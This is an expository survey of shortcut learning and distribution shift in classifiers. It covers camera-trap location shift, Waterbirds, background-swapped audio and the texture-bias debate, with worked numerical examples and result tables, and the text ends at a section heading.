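A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across the environments considered, such as hospitals, cameras or years. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which is a model's use of that correlation. A data set can contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores.

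Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, for example if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. For predicting the bird's habitat, the background is the relevant feature. A correlation of any strength, even a perfect one, can be spurious. Steinmann and colleagues also recommend reserving "confounder" for its causal meaning of a common cause, although many machine learning papers use it for the shortcut feature. A bird's build and abilities, for instance, are a common cause because they influence both where it lives and which type people assign it to.

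*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but once the objects could appear anywhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect a classifier to use shape, but nothing in the training data favors shape over the other two.

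An ordinary overfitted rule, such as a lookup table of training images, fails in a different place:

| Rule | Training images | New images from the same source | Images from a changed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | right | often wrong | often wrong |
| Shortcut | right | right | often wrong |
| Intended | right | right | right |

A test set from a random split can therefore reveal overfitting but not a shortcut. More data from the same source reduces overfitting, but location would still predict the label just as well after adding a million more stars and moons in the same corners.

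### Shape and background: two ways to arrive at a shortcut

Suppose each image shows an object from one of two equally common classes. The object's shape and the background each indicate one of the classes, and they are independent given the true class. In the training distribution, shape indicates the correct class 80% of the time and background does so 95% of the time.

For independent clues, the log-odds add. Shape contributes ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. When the two agree, the total is 4.33, which is a 98.7% probability that the class they indicate is correct. When they conflict, the total is 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55 in favor of the class the background indicates, a probability of 83%. Shape therefore affects only the classifier's confidence. The best possible classifier for this distribution always chooses the class the background indicates, and it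 is right 95% of the time.

If the background now agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the classifier scores 10%, while a rule that looks only at shape still scores 80%. The classifier remains almost as confident as before, giving its answers an average probability of 87%. Unlimited data and a perfect optimizer would have produced the same classifier, because it exactly minimizes the population risk. We call this the noisy-shape case.

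In the perfect-shape case, shape agrees with the label 100% of the time in training and background still agrees 95% of the time, so the shape rule now has no error and the background rule has 5% error. The exact risk minimizer uses shape, and changing the background does not increase its error. If a trained network follows the background anyway, the cause must be the finite sample or the training procedure.

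With only 20 training images, the chance that the background agrees with every label is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and then both rules fit equally well. With 1,000 images there will be about 50 exceptions, so the background rule alone no longer fits. But a large network can use the background for 950 images and memorize the other 50, which also gives zero training error. Empirical risk minimization has no preference between this solution and the shape rule, so the implicit bias of the optimizer and the architecture decides. (If background had agreed 100% of the time as well, like location in the stars and moons, the two rules would tie even on population risk, and no amount of such data could separate them.)

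Steinmann and colleagues write that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one, and also when the shortcut is merely easier to learn. They add that overparameterized models are especially prone to memorizing the exceptions. When shape is a noisy predictor of the label, a better optimizer or more data from the same source only brings the model closer to the background rule, so the objective or the data distribution has to change. When shape predicts the label perfectly, more data or another optimizer may be enough. With real images it is often hard to know which case applies, because nobody knows how accurate the best shape rule would be.

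The change of background is a concept shift, since the same combination of shape and background now has different label probabilities. It is also a subpopulation shift if groups are defined by label and background, because only the group sizes change.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution will work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of current users and then given to a new user. For a family H of two-class models, every model h in H satisfies

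error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on inputs from P and how often they disagree on inputs from Q. It is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence. λ is the sum of the errors under P and Q of the best joint model, which is the model in H with the smallest such sum.

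The proof takes three steps:

- If h is wrong on an input from Q, then either the best joint model is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the error of h under Q is at most the joint model's error under Q plus their rate of disagreement there.
- By the definition of D, this rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement under P.
- Under P, two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors under P.

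Adding these up gives the bound, with the joint model's two errors making up λ.

In the noisy-shape case, suppose H contains the shape rule, the background rule and their opposites. Shape and background conflict on 23% of images in training and 74% after the shift, so D is 0.51. The shape rule is the best joint model, with an error of 0.20 under both distributions, so λ is 0.40. The bound for the background rule is 0.05 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 0.96, and its actual error is 0.90. The bound for the shape rule is 0.20 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 1.11, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

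The bound is lower for the worse rule because D and λ are the same for every model in H, so only the training error differs between models. Choosing the model with the lowest bound therefore means choosing the one with the lowest error under P. The bound is useful for judging whether a family of models can transfer from P to Q, but it can't be used to find the model that avoids the shortcut.

One can estimate D from unlabeled inputs, roughly by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The better the classifier does, the larger D is. λ is harder to estimate because it depends on labels from Q. For the spam filter, Ben-David and colleagues assume that users generally agree about what spam is. If λ is large, no model in the family does well on both distributions, and a low training error gives no reason to expect a low error in use.

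Even a few labels from Q can change the result. Ben-David and colleagues also studied learners that minimize a weighted mixture of the errors on the two sources. In the noisy-shape case, the shape rule has a lower mixed error than the background rule once Q has more than about 18% of the weight.

### Why no method can handle every shift

Suppose the clinic's records contain no children, but 30% of the patients across town are children. Two versions of the town could be identical except that each child has flu in one and not in the other. The clinic's records are the same in both versions, so any training method produces the same model. Its prediction for each child is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 30%, and one of them is at least 15%. Zhao proves more generally that no method that learns only from training data can guarantee a low error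 if some inputs have probability zero in training but not in use, and nothing restricts their labels. Unlabeled data about the children, such as photographs, would not help, because only the labels differ between the two versions.

Some assumption has to connect P with Q. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three candidates for a learner that has labeled examples from P and unlabeled ones from Q:

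1. The two distributions of inputs are similar.
2. Some model in the family has a low error on both distributions.
3. The shift is a covariate shift, so P(y|x) stays the same.

If either of the first two assumptions is missing, the others are not enough for any algorithm. Covariate shift is therefore a rather weak assumption, though many methods make no other. A fixed rule linking inputs to labels helps little if the training data do not determine that rule where the new inputs fall. Even under very strong assumptions about P and Q, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger, as Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. In at least some of the settings they study, most of these examples can be unlabeled, which makes the requirement easier to meet than it sounds.

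Zhao describes a recent approach with a more modest aim. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner examines unlabeled data from Q and must either return a model with low error or reject the data.

### Importance weighting

If the shift is a covariate shift and Q is known, one can correct the training average directly by giving each training example the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). An input three times as common in use as in training then counts three times. Averaging w(x)·loss over P multiplies each input's probability P(x) by Q(x)/P(x), which leaves Q(x), so the weighted average estimates the risk under Q. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces this correction to Shimodaira's work of 2000. The correction matters mainly when the family of models is too small to contain the true relation. For example, a straight line can't match a curve everywhere, so it has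 to be accurate where the new inputs are.

The method can't correct for inputs that never occur in training, because their weights would be infinite. The weights also depend on estimates of P and Q, which get worse as the two distributions move apart. And if P(y|x) changes, weights based on x are wrong. In the noisy-shape case, for example, weighting each combination of shape and background by its new frequency would give the background rule an estimated accuracy of 87%, while its real accuracy is 10%.

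Weights can handle that case only if they also depend on the label. Wiles and colleagues weight each combination of attributes, usually to make all combinations equally common. The 5% of images whose background conflicts with the label then get a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and the other 95% get 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. Background no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the best classifier uses shape. This method requires a record of the background in every training image.

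Large weights add noise, which reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and unbalanced data sets, uses this formula and notes its origin in survey sampling. With 1,000 images and the weights above, it gives about 190, because the 50 rare images make up half of the total weight. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) found simple cases in which importance weighting fails, and they proved learning guarantees for cases where the average squared weight is finite. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), a larger average squared weight means a smaller effective sample size, which is a reason to cap the weights. Another remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the noise but leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

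In large networks the weights may stop having any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found across a range of architectures and data sets that weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades with further training if the network can separate the training data. The maximum-margin theorem suggests why. An example's influence falls off like e^(−m), with m = y(w·x), so multiplying that influence by 19, the ratio of the two weights above, has the same effect as lowering m by ln 19 = 2.94. When the parameter vector has length 10, this is equivalent to moving the example 0.29 closer to the boundary, and at length 1,000 only 0.003. The shift approaches zero as the vector grows, so the final direction is the same as without weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep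 learning*, used the implicit bias of gradient descent to develop a formal theory of the effect.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization (weight decay) restores some of the effect of importance weighting, while dropout does not. This makes sense if the L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing. But they point out that the engineer then has to tune the regularization strength to get the right amount of weighting. In a small later test on CIFAR-10 (*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, 2025), L2 regularization again restored some of the effect and dropout did not.

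### How to measure a failure

There are three common measures, and they can rank the same failures differently. The absolute drop is the accuracy under P minus the accuracy under Q. The relative increase in error is the error rate under Q divided by the error rate under P. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, usually a pairing of label and spurious feature. The noisy-shape case gives:

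| Rule | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Absolute drop | Error multiplied by | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 10% | 85 points | 18 | 0% |
| Shape | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1 | 80% |

Of the three measures, only worst-group accuracy reveals the problem before any shift. The background rule misclassifies every image whose background conflicts with its label, and such images already make up 5% of an ordinary test set. To compute worst-group accuracy, the engineer needs to know which images these are.

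A drop in accuracy does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. If a clinic starts to see mostly borderline temperatures, accuracy falls even for the best possible model, because the new cases are harder. It helps to know how accurate people, or a model trained on the new data, can be on those cases.

"Catastrophic" needs a separate threshold for each measure. An absolute drop in accuracy is catastrophic if it leaves the model no more accurate than always guessing the most common label. With two equally common classes, a fall from 95% to 50% is catastrophic. With a thousand, a fall from 80% to 40% is serious, but the model is still far more accurate than guessing.

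When a model's error rises, it makes sense to compare the new error rate with that of whatever the model replaced. Suppose nurses misjudge 4% of cases. A model whose error rises from 0.1% to 1% makes ten times as many mistakes as before, but still fewer than the nurses. A model whose error rises from 1% to 5% makes only five times as many, but that is more than the nurses make, so the clinic would be better off without it.

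Worst-group accuracy below chance is catastrophic, because the model is then wrong about that group more often than a coin toss would be. The group has to be large enough to give a reliable estimate. With 50 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way, and the lowest score among many small groups will be low partly by luck.

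## Failures when the background changes

Ecologists leave cameras at fixed spots in the wild, where heat or motion triggers them. These camera traps take far more pictures than people can sort by hand, so ecologists want classifiers that learn from a few locations and then work at new ones. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used camera-trap pictures to measure how much accuracy falls when the location changes. The pictures suit this because the background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses or frames the scene.

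### The same animals at new locations

The data set has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. Its 15 animal classes are either single species, such as coyote, or groups, such as birds. All the locations are in one region, so the species stay much the same while the surroundings differ.

Beery and colleagues trained on pictures taken at ten locations on even days (13,553 images, after setting some aside for validation) and tested on pictures taken at the same locations on odd days (15,827 images). Nine other locations supplied 23,275 test images, and the last location supplied validation images. Alternating the days kept the test at the training locations easy. When they split the data at a single date instead, seasonal changes in the vegetation and the mix of species made the test harder. The study therefore compares performance at new locations with close to the best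 case at old ones.

Beery and colleagues took an Inception-v3 classifier pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on the camera-trap images with RMSProp, a variant of SGD, using random crops, mirroring and color changes. They saved two versions of each network, one that did well on validation images from the training locations and one that did well at the separate validation location. They intended the second for the new locations, so the results there already benefit from some selection for generalization.

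The cameras take up to five pictures in a row, about one per second, so there are several ways to count errors:

| What counts as correct | Full image, seen locations | Full image, new locations | Cropped animal, seen locations | Cropped animal, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction for each image | 19.06% error | 41.04% error | 8.14% error | 19.56% error |
| The most confident prediction in a sequence | 17.70% | 34.53% | 7.06% | 15.77% |
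| Any correct prediction in a sequence | 14.92% | 28.69% | 5.52% | 12.06% |

On single full images, the error rate more than doubled, from 19.06% to 41.04%. The network still did far better than random guessing among 15 classes, which would be wrong 93% of the time. But the gap remained even when a sequence counted as correct if the network classified at least one of its images correctly.

A different mix of species probably doesn't explain the gap, because the overall mix was similar in the two test sets. A shortage of pictures from each training location probably doesn't explain it either. In a supplementary experiment with cropped animals, Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from each location, and accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although they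 expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap. They estimated that a class needs about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as 500 examples give at locations seen in training. This estimate is rough because it comes from straight lines that fit the data poorly (the average r² was 0.26).

A network could use the location as a shortcut, because each location has its own mix of species. If most of the animals at one camera are domestic cats, a network that recognizes the rocks there can guess "cat" for any blurry shape and usually be right. At a new camera with similar rocks, the animals may be bobcats, and the same guess would be wrong. The main experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

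### What cropping out the animal shows

Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on images cropped to the animals, using rectangles drawn by crowd workers. Error fell from 41.04% to 19.56% at new locations and from 19.06% to 8.14% at seen locations. The gap therefore shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the relative increase in error from seen to new locations grew from 115% to 140%. If scenery were the only cause of the failure, cropping should have closed most of the gap.

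Cropping removes scenery, but it also makes the animal larger. The network shrinks every input to 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant animal may cover only a few pixels of a full picture but most of a crop. This helps at any location, and error did fall at both kinds of location. We therefore can't conclude from the percentage points that scenery causes half of the failure.

The gap that remains after cropping is better evidence that something besides scenery matters, although the cropped images still include some of the grass or rock behind the animal. Lighting may contribute, since some cameras use infrared and others a white flash. The camera's height and angle also affect how an animal looks. In one of the failures that Beery and colleagues print, the network classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with 84% confidence. Scenery, lighting, camera and viewpoint all change together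 from one location to the next, so the experiment can't measure their separate effects.

Moving to new locations reduced the networks' ability to find animals much less than their ability to identify the species. Beery and colleagues trained detectors to draw a box around each animal and scored them by mean average precision, which rewards finding animals without false alarms. One detector's score fell from 77.1% at seen locations to 70.2% at new ones. When the scoring used the most confident detection in each sequence, the score fell only from 84.8% to 84.1%. This suggests that at a new location, a network often still finds the animal but gets the species wrong.

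The paper opens with three pictures of cows that people often cite as evidence of this kind of failure. A commercial classifier labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The pictures illustrate the problem well, but three chosen examples can't show how often it happens. The classifier also lists whatever it recognizes in a scene, so its labels for the beach were reasonable, and "cow" might have ranked just below the top five.

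### Changing only the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of their photographs and pasting them into others. They used ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish. In one set of test images, each object got a new background from its own class, so a fish might move from one river to another. In a second set, the background came from a random class and carried no information about the label. They call the difference in accuracy between the two sets the background gap. Both sets contain the same kinds of cut-and-paste artifacts, so these largely cancel out, which would not happen in a comparison with the original photographs.

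They found that networks use the background even when the object is in plain view, and often misclassify an object whose background suggests another class. Networks could also classify images from the background alone with accuracy well above chance. This shows that backgrounds in an ordinary photo collection contain information about the labels, so using them can reduce the empirical risk.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. The network misclassified up to 87.5% of objects on at least one of the backgrounds searched. This figure can be high even if few swaps cause errors. If each background had an independent 1% chance of causing an error, trying 200 backgrounds on an object would still give an 87% chance of at least one error. The background gap is a better measure of how ordinary changes of scene affect the network, while the search result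 matters if someone can choose the background to fool it.

A background can harm accuracy by containing misleading clues or by lacking the usual ones. One way to separate these effects is to remove the scenery, as *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) does in control images that place the object on plain black, plain white or random noise.

Swapping backgrounds at test time shows what an existing network relies on, but researchers also need to control the training data to study how that reliance arises. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built the Waterbirds data set for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and the ocean. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Only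 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

In the test set, half of each type of bird appears on each background, so there are enough unusual pairings to measure accuracy on them. A ResNet-50 trained by ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its accuracy was 60.0% on the worst group, waterbirds on land. This group makes up 1.2% of the training data, so its 40% error rate adds only half a percentage point to the average error.

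The network had classified nearly all its training images correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but this accuracy did not carry over to new waterbirds on land. It must have memorized many of the training exceptions, as a network can in the perfect-shape case. Sagawa and colleagues chose the strength of the correlation themselves, so Waterbirds shows what ERM can do with a 95% correlation, but not how common such correlations are in unedited photographs.

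### Camera traps in 2025 and 2026

Testing at new locations has become normal practice for camera-trap models. The yearly iWildCam competitions split their data this way from 2018 to 2021. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes training images from 323 locations and test images from 91 others, across 12 countries.

Recent classifiers still make more errors at new locations than at seen ones, and not all of them do better there than Inception-v3 did in 2018. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (*WildIng*, 2026) trained several models on the 2018 training locations and tested them at both seen and new ones. The models build on versions of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. WildCLIP retrains CLIP's image network on camera-trap pictures, while a linear probe leaves that network unchanged and trains a linear classifier on its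 output. Their own model, WildIng, combines the image with a description of the animal that another AI model writes from the picture. They reasoned that a description of the animal's appearance should change less between locations than the picture does.

Converting their accuracies to error rates allows a rough comparison with the cropped animals of 2018:

| Model | Error at seen locations | Error at new locations | Relative increase |
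|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (2018) | 8.1% | 19.6% | 140% |
| WildCLIP | 8.3% | 15.5% | 87% |
| WildIng | 15.9% | 24.2% | 52% |
| CLIP with a linear probe | 21.9% | 32.8% | 50% |

WildCLIP makes about as many errors as Inception-v3 at seen locations and four percentage points fewer at new ones. The comparison is only rough because Santamaria and colleagues used an automatic detector to select and crop the images, whereas people drew the boxes for the 2018 crops. The relative increase in errors from seen to new locations is a poor way to choose a model, because it is smallest for the linear probe, which makes the most errors at both.

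Part of the gap may arise because the nine locations that the 2018 study held out are probably somewhat harder, although Beery and colleagues picked them at random. Santamaria and colleagues also tested models that had never trained on this data set, and these models did worse on the nine locations even though every location was new to them. CLIP without any camera-trap training was right on 39.1% of images from the ten training locations and 34.7% of images from the other nine. A version of WildCLIP trained only on African pictures was right on 41.6% and 37.5%, respectively.

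How much of the gap this explains depends on how the gap is measured. The African-trained WildCLIP has a gap of 4.1 percentage points, more than half of the 7.2 points for the WildCLIP in the table. But its error rate is only 7% higher at the nine locations, compared with 87% higher for the WildCLIP in the table. Accuracy at seen and new locations alone is therefore not enough to measure the damage precisely. It would help to train a second model on other pictures from the cameras at the nine locations and test it there.

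Santamaria and colleagues also report a much larger drop in accuracy, from 84.8% to 16.2%, for a CLIP model with a small trainable add-on called an adapter. They trained the adapter on pictures from the Serengeti and tested the model on pictures from the United States. The continent, the cameras and the animals all changed, and the number of classes went from 46 to 16, so the drop does not measure background effects. A fairer comparison is with the original CLIP, which got 34.7% of the same American pictures right. Training the adapter on African pictures therefore cut accuracy on the American ones by more than half.

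Ordinary ERM with ResNet-50, which researchers still use as a baseline, does poorly at new locations. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, Chen and Seghouane (2026) used a version of the data set with four locations, ten classes and 24,788 images. They trained on three locations at a time, with Adam, and tested on the fourth. Accuracy averaged 49.0% and ranged from 40.8% to 55.4% across locations. The usual reference figure, from the DomainBed test suite, is 46.1%. These scores come only from new locations, so they don't show how much accuracy falls when the location changes.

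### Backgrounds made of sound

Audio classifiers can also learn to rely on background sounds. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixed sounds such as coughs and pig noises with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells and vacuum cleaners. The background was 8 decibels quieter than the main sound, a difference typical of everyday noise. Annotators checked the 50,116 mixtures and removed those with problems, such as a background that drowned out the main sound, leaving 16,378.

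The task is few-shot classification, in which a classifier gets one or five labeled examples of each class and must then label ten new recordings per class. In the matched condition, each class has the same backgrounds in the examples and in the new recordings. In the changed condition, the backgrounds differ, and a background sound that accompanied one class may now accompany another. With large pretrained audio networks, Abu Ayoub and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied only the method that turns its features into a decision. This setting therefore differs from ERM on a large data set. With so few examples, background and class can easily be perfectly correlated, as position and shape were in the stars and moons.

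The simplest method, called a prototype classifier, averages the features of the examples for each class and assigns a new recording to the class with the nearest average. The table shows some results with five examples per class, including the largest and smallest drops among the large networks:

| Audio network | Classification method | Matched backgrounds | Changed backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
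| Conv64, a small network | Prototype | 71.9% | 61.2% | 10.8 points |
| CLAP | Prototype | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 points |
| AudioMAE | Hela-VFA | 93.6% | 75.0% | 18.6 points |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Proto-LP | 98.2% | 96.7% | 1.5 points |

A larger pretrained network makes fewer errors overall but doesn't remove the problem. With CLAP, changing the backgrounds almost tripled the prototype classifier's error rate, from 4.7% to 13.0%. The drop in accuracy was often larger with five examples than with one, perhaps because more examples with the same backgrounds make the background seem a more reliable clue. With Conv64 and a single example, the prototype classifier lost only 2.3 points, and a few other methods did slightly better with changed backgrounds, though the differences were within the noise. Abu Ayoub and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim a gap for every method and every number of examples.

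They also tested some methods on new recordings with no background. Accuracy was lower than with matched backgrounds but higher than with changed ones, so a misleading background reduced accuracy more than a missing one.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that a new background mostly changes the length of a recording's feature vector and leaves its direction alone. If so, methods that compare only directions should be more robust. The results for large networks don't fit this well. Baseline++, which compares directions, lost 8.7 points with CLAP, while the ordinary Baseline method lost 8.5.

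The most robust method, Proto-LP, also has the advantage of labeling all the new recordings together. It uses the similarities among them, so it can learn from unlabeled examples of the changed backgrounds. This works for a batch of stored recordings, but not for a device that has to classify each cough as it happens.

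## Failures when texture changes, and the dispute over texture bias

An animal pasted onto a new background keeps its own fur or feathers, so the background experiments don't show how much a network depends on the object's surface. Texture is a pattern with much the same statistics all over, such as fur, elephant skin or a wall of bottles. Shape is the contours that give an object its form. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both indicate "cat", so accuracy on such photographs can't show which one a network uses.

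In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images with the shape of one kind of object and the texture of another. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50 and Inception, apply the same small filters at every position of an image.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For man-made objects, the texture photographs showed many of the objects side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then applied style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one picture while matching the surface statistics of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made five images for each of the 256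 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They excluded from their analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

The whole study had 97 observers in nine experiments, and ten of them did this one. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions favored neither cue. The table shows how often people and networks chose the shape category, among answers that matched either cue:

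| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The first column is usually called shape bias, but we call it shape preference here. It excludes the many answers that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the test on their own ResNet-50. The network gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. Its shape preference was 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%, close to the original result.

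An image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so a network that labels it "elephant" hasn't made an error. The experiment measures whether the network follows shape or texture when they conflict. Testing whether a network fails when texture changes requires images that do have a correct label.

### Accuracy on restyled photographs

For that purpose, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked out of 1,000. BagNet-9 is a version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

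| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet-50 | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 92.9% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 79.0% | 10.0% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet | 82.6% | 10.9% |

Restyling raised the error of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 7.1% to 83.6%. The network was still right 16.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The restyled images are harder to classify, but a network trained on them had an error of 21.0%, so lost information can account for at most about 14 of the 76.5 points. The rest of the increase comes from what the ordinary network learned. Restyling also changes colors and roughens contours, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of texture alone.

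The network trained on restyled images had a shape preference of 81%. Since the architecture was the same, convolution does not force a network to rely on texture. BagNet-9 reached 70.0% on ImageNet with patches too small to contain the outline of most objects, so texture is useful for classifying ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture preference in a network trained on Open Images, another large photo collection, so the preference isn't peculiar to ImageNet.

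According to an appendix, training on restyled images started from a network already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results. The network had therefore seen ordinary textures before, and the 82.6% on ordinary photographs may partly reflect that, not just how well shape learned from paintings transfers back to photographs.

A stronger shape preference did not guarantee robustness to other changes either. On 15 image corruptions, such as noise, fog and blur, the ordinary network had an average error score of 76.7, where lower is better. The network trained only on restyled images scored 77.3, and one trained on both ordinary and restyled images scored 69.3.

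### Augmentation as a cause of texture preference

If the architecture doesn't force a texture preference, part of the preference might come from how engineers prepare the training images. They usually crop each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge the crop. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this removes outlines while leaving texture intact. When they cropped from the center instead, shape preference rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and also rose in the three other architectures they tried. Engineers use random crops because they improve ordinary accuracy, which fell by about six points in ResNet-50 with center crops.

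Hermann and colleagues then added further augmentations one after another, starting from the usual recipe:

| Training recipe (cumulative) | Shape preference | ImageNet, top-1 | Stylized-ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 17.0% |
| + color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 20.5% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 21.9% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 24.3% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 28.2% |
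| + augmentation applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 28.8% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 28.4% |

The final network has a shape preference even though it was trained without restyled images. But its top-5 accuracy on restyled images is only 28.4%, compared with 79.0% for the network trained on them. The last step raised shape preference by seven points without improving accuracy on restyled images. Shape preference is therefore a poor measure of how badly a network will fail on such images.

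Architecture and training objective had smaller effects. Replacing convolution with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, gave a shape preference of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching ResNet-50. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that learns without labels, reached 37.0%. Ordinary supervised training with the same augmentations reached 40.4%, so the augmentations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

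Hermann and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the shape and texture categories of cue-conflict images from the inner layers of ImageNet networks. At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers were correct 77.9% of the time for shape and 65.6% for texture. For ResNet-50, they were correct 66.2% of the time for shape and 80.9% for texture. So a network can represent an object's shape quite well and still classify the image by its texture.

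### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the experiment:

1. Style transfer carries over more than texture. The "texture" of a chair can include its colors and pieces of its outline, so a network that answers "chair" may be using those.
2. The texture fills the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN adds up evidence from all positions, so the texture class starts with an advantage.
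3. People answered by clicking icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have drawn them towards shape.

Geirhos and colleagues had run a control that bears on the second objection. When they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' texture preference was weaker, as expected if the textured background had inflated the original figures. The researchers cautioned, however, that these images are harder to interpret. In another control, they told people to ignore shape and choose the texture category, and the answers still showed a substantial shape preference. This doesn't answer the third objection if the icons were the same, but that objection applies only to the human results and can't explain why the networks chose texture.

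Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how recognizable the two cues are. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of images and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. People had recognized almost all of the original texture photographs, so the style transfer probably made the textures harder to identify. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could make it out more easily than texture.

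Kim and colleagues also built a new test that shows shape and texture separately, using classes where one or the other is distinctive, such as clocks for shape and brain coral for texture. They score a network by how high it ranks the correct label among all its labels. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The new images never put the two cues in competition, so the score doesn't measure a preference, although Kim and colleagues call it one. It shows that ResNet-50 recognizes distinctive shapes and distinctive textures about equally well. The network could still favor texture when both are present.

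### Suppressing one cue at a time

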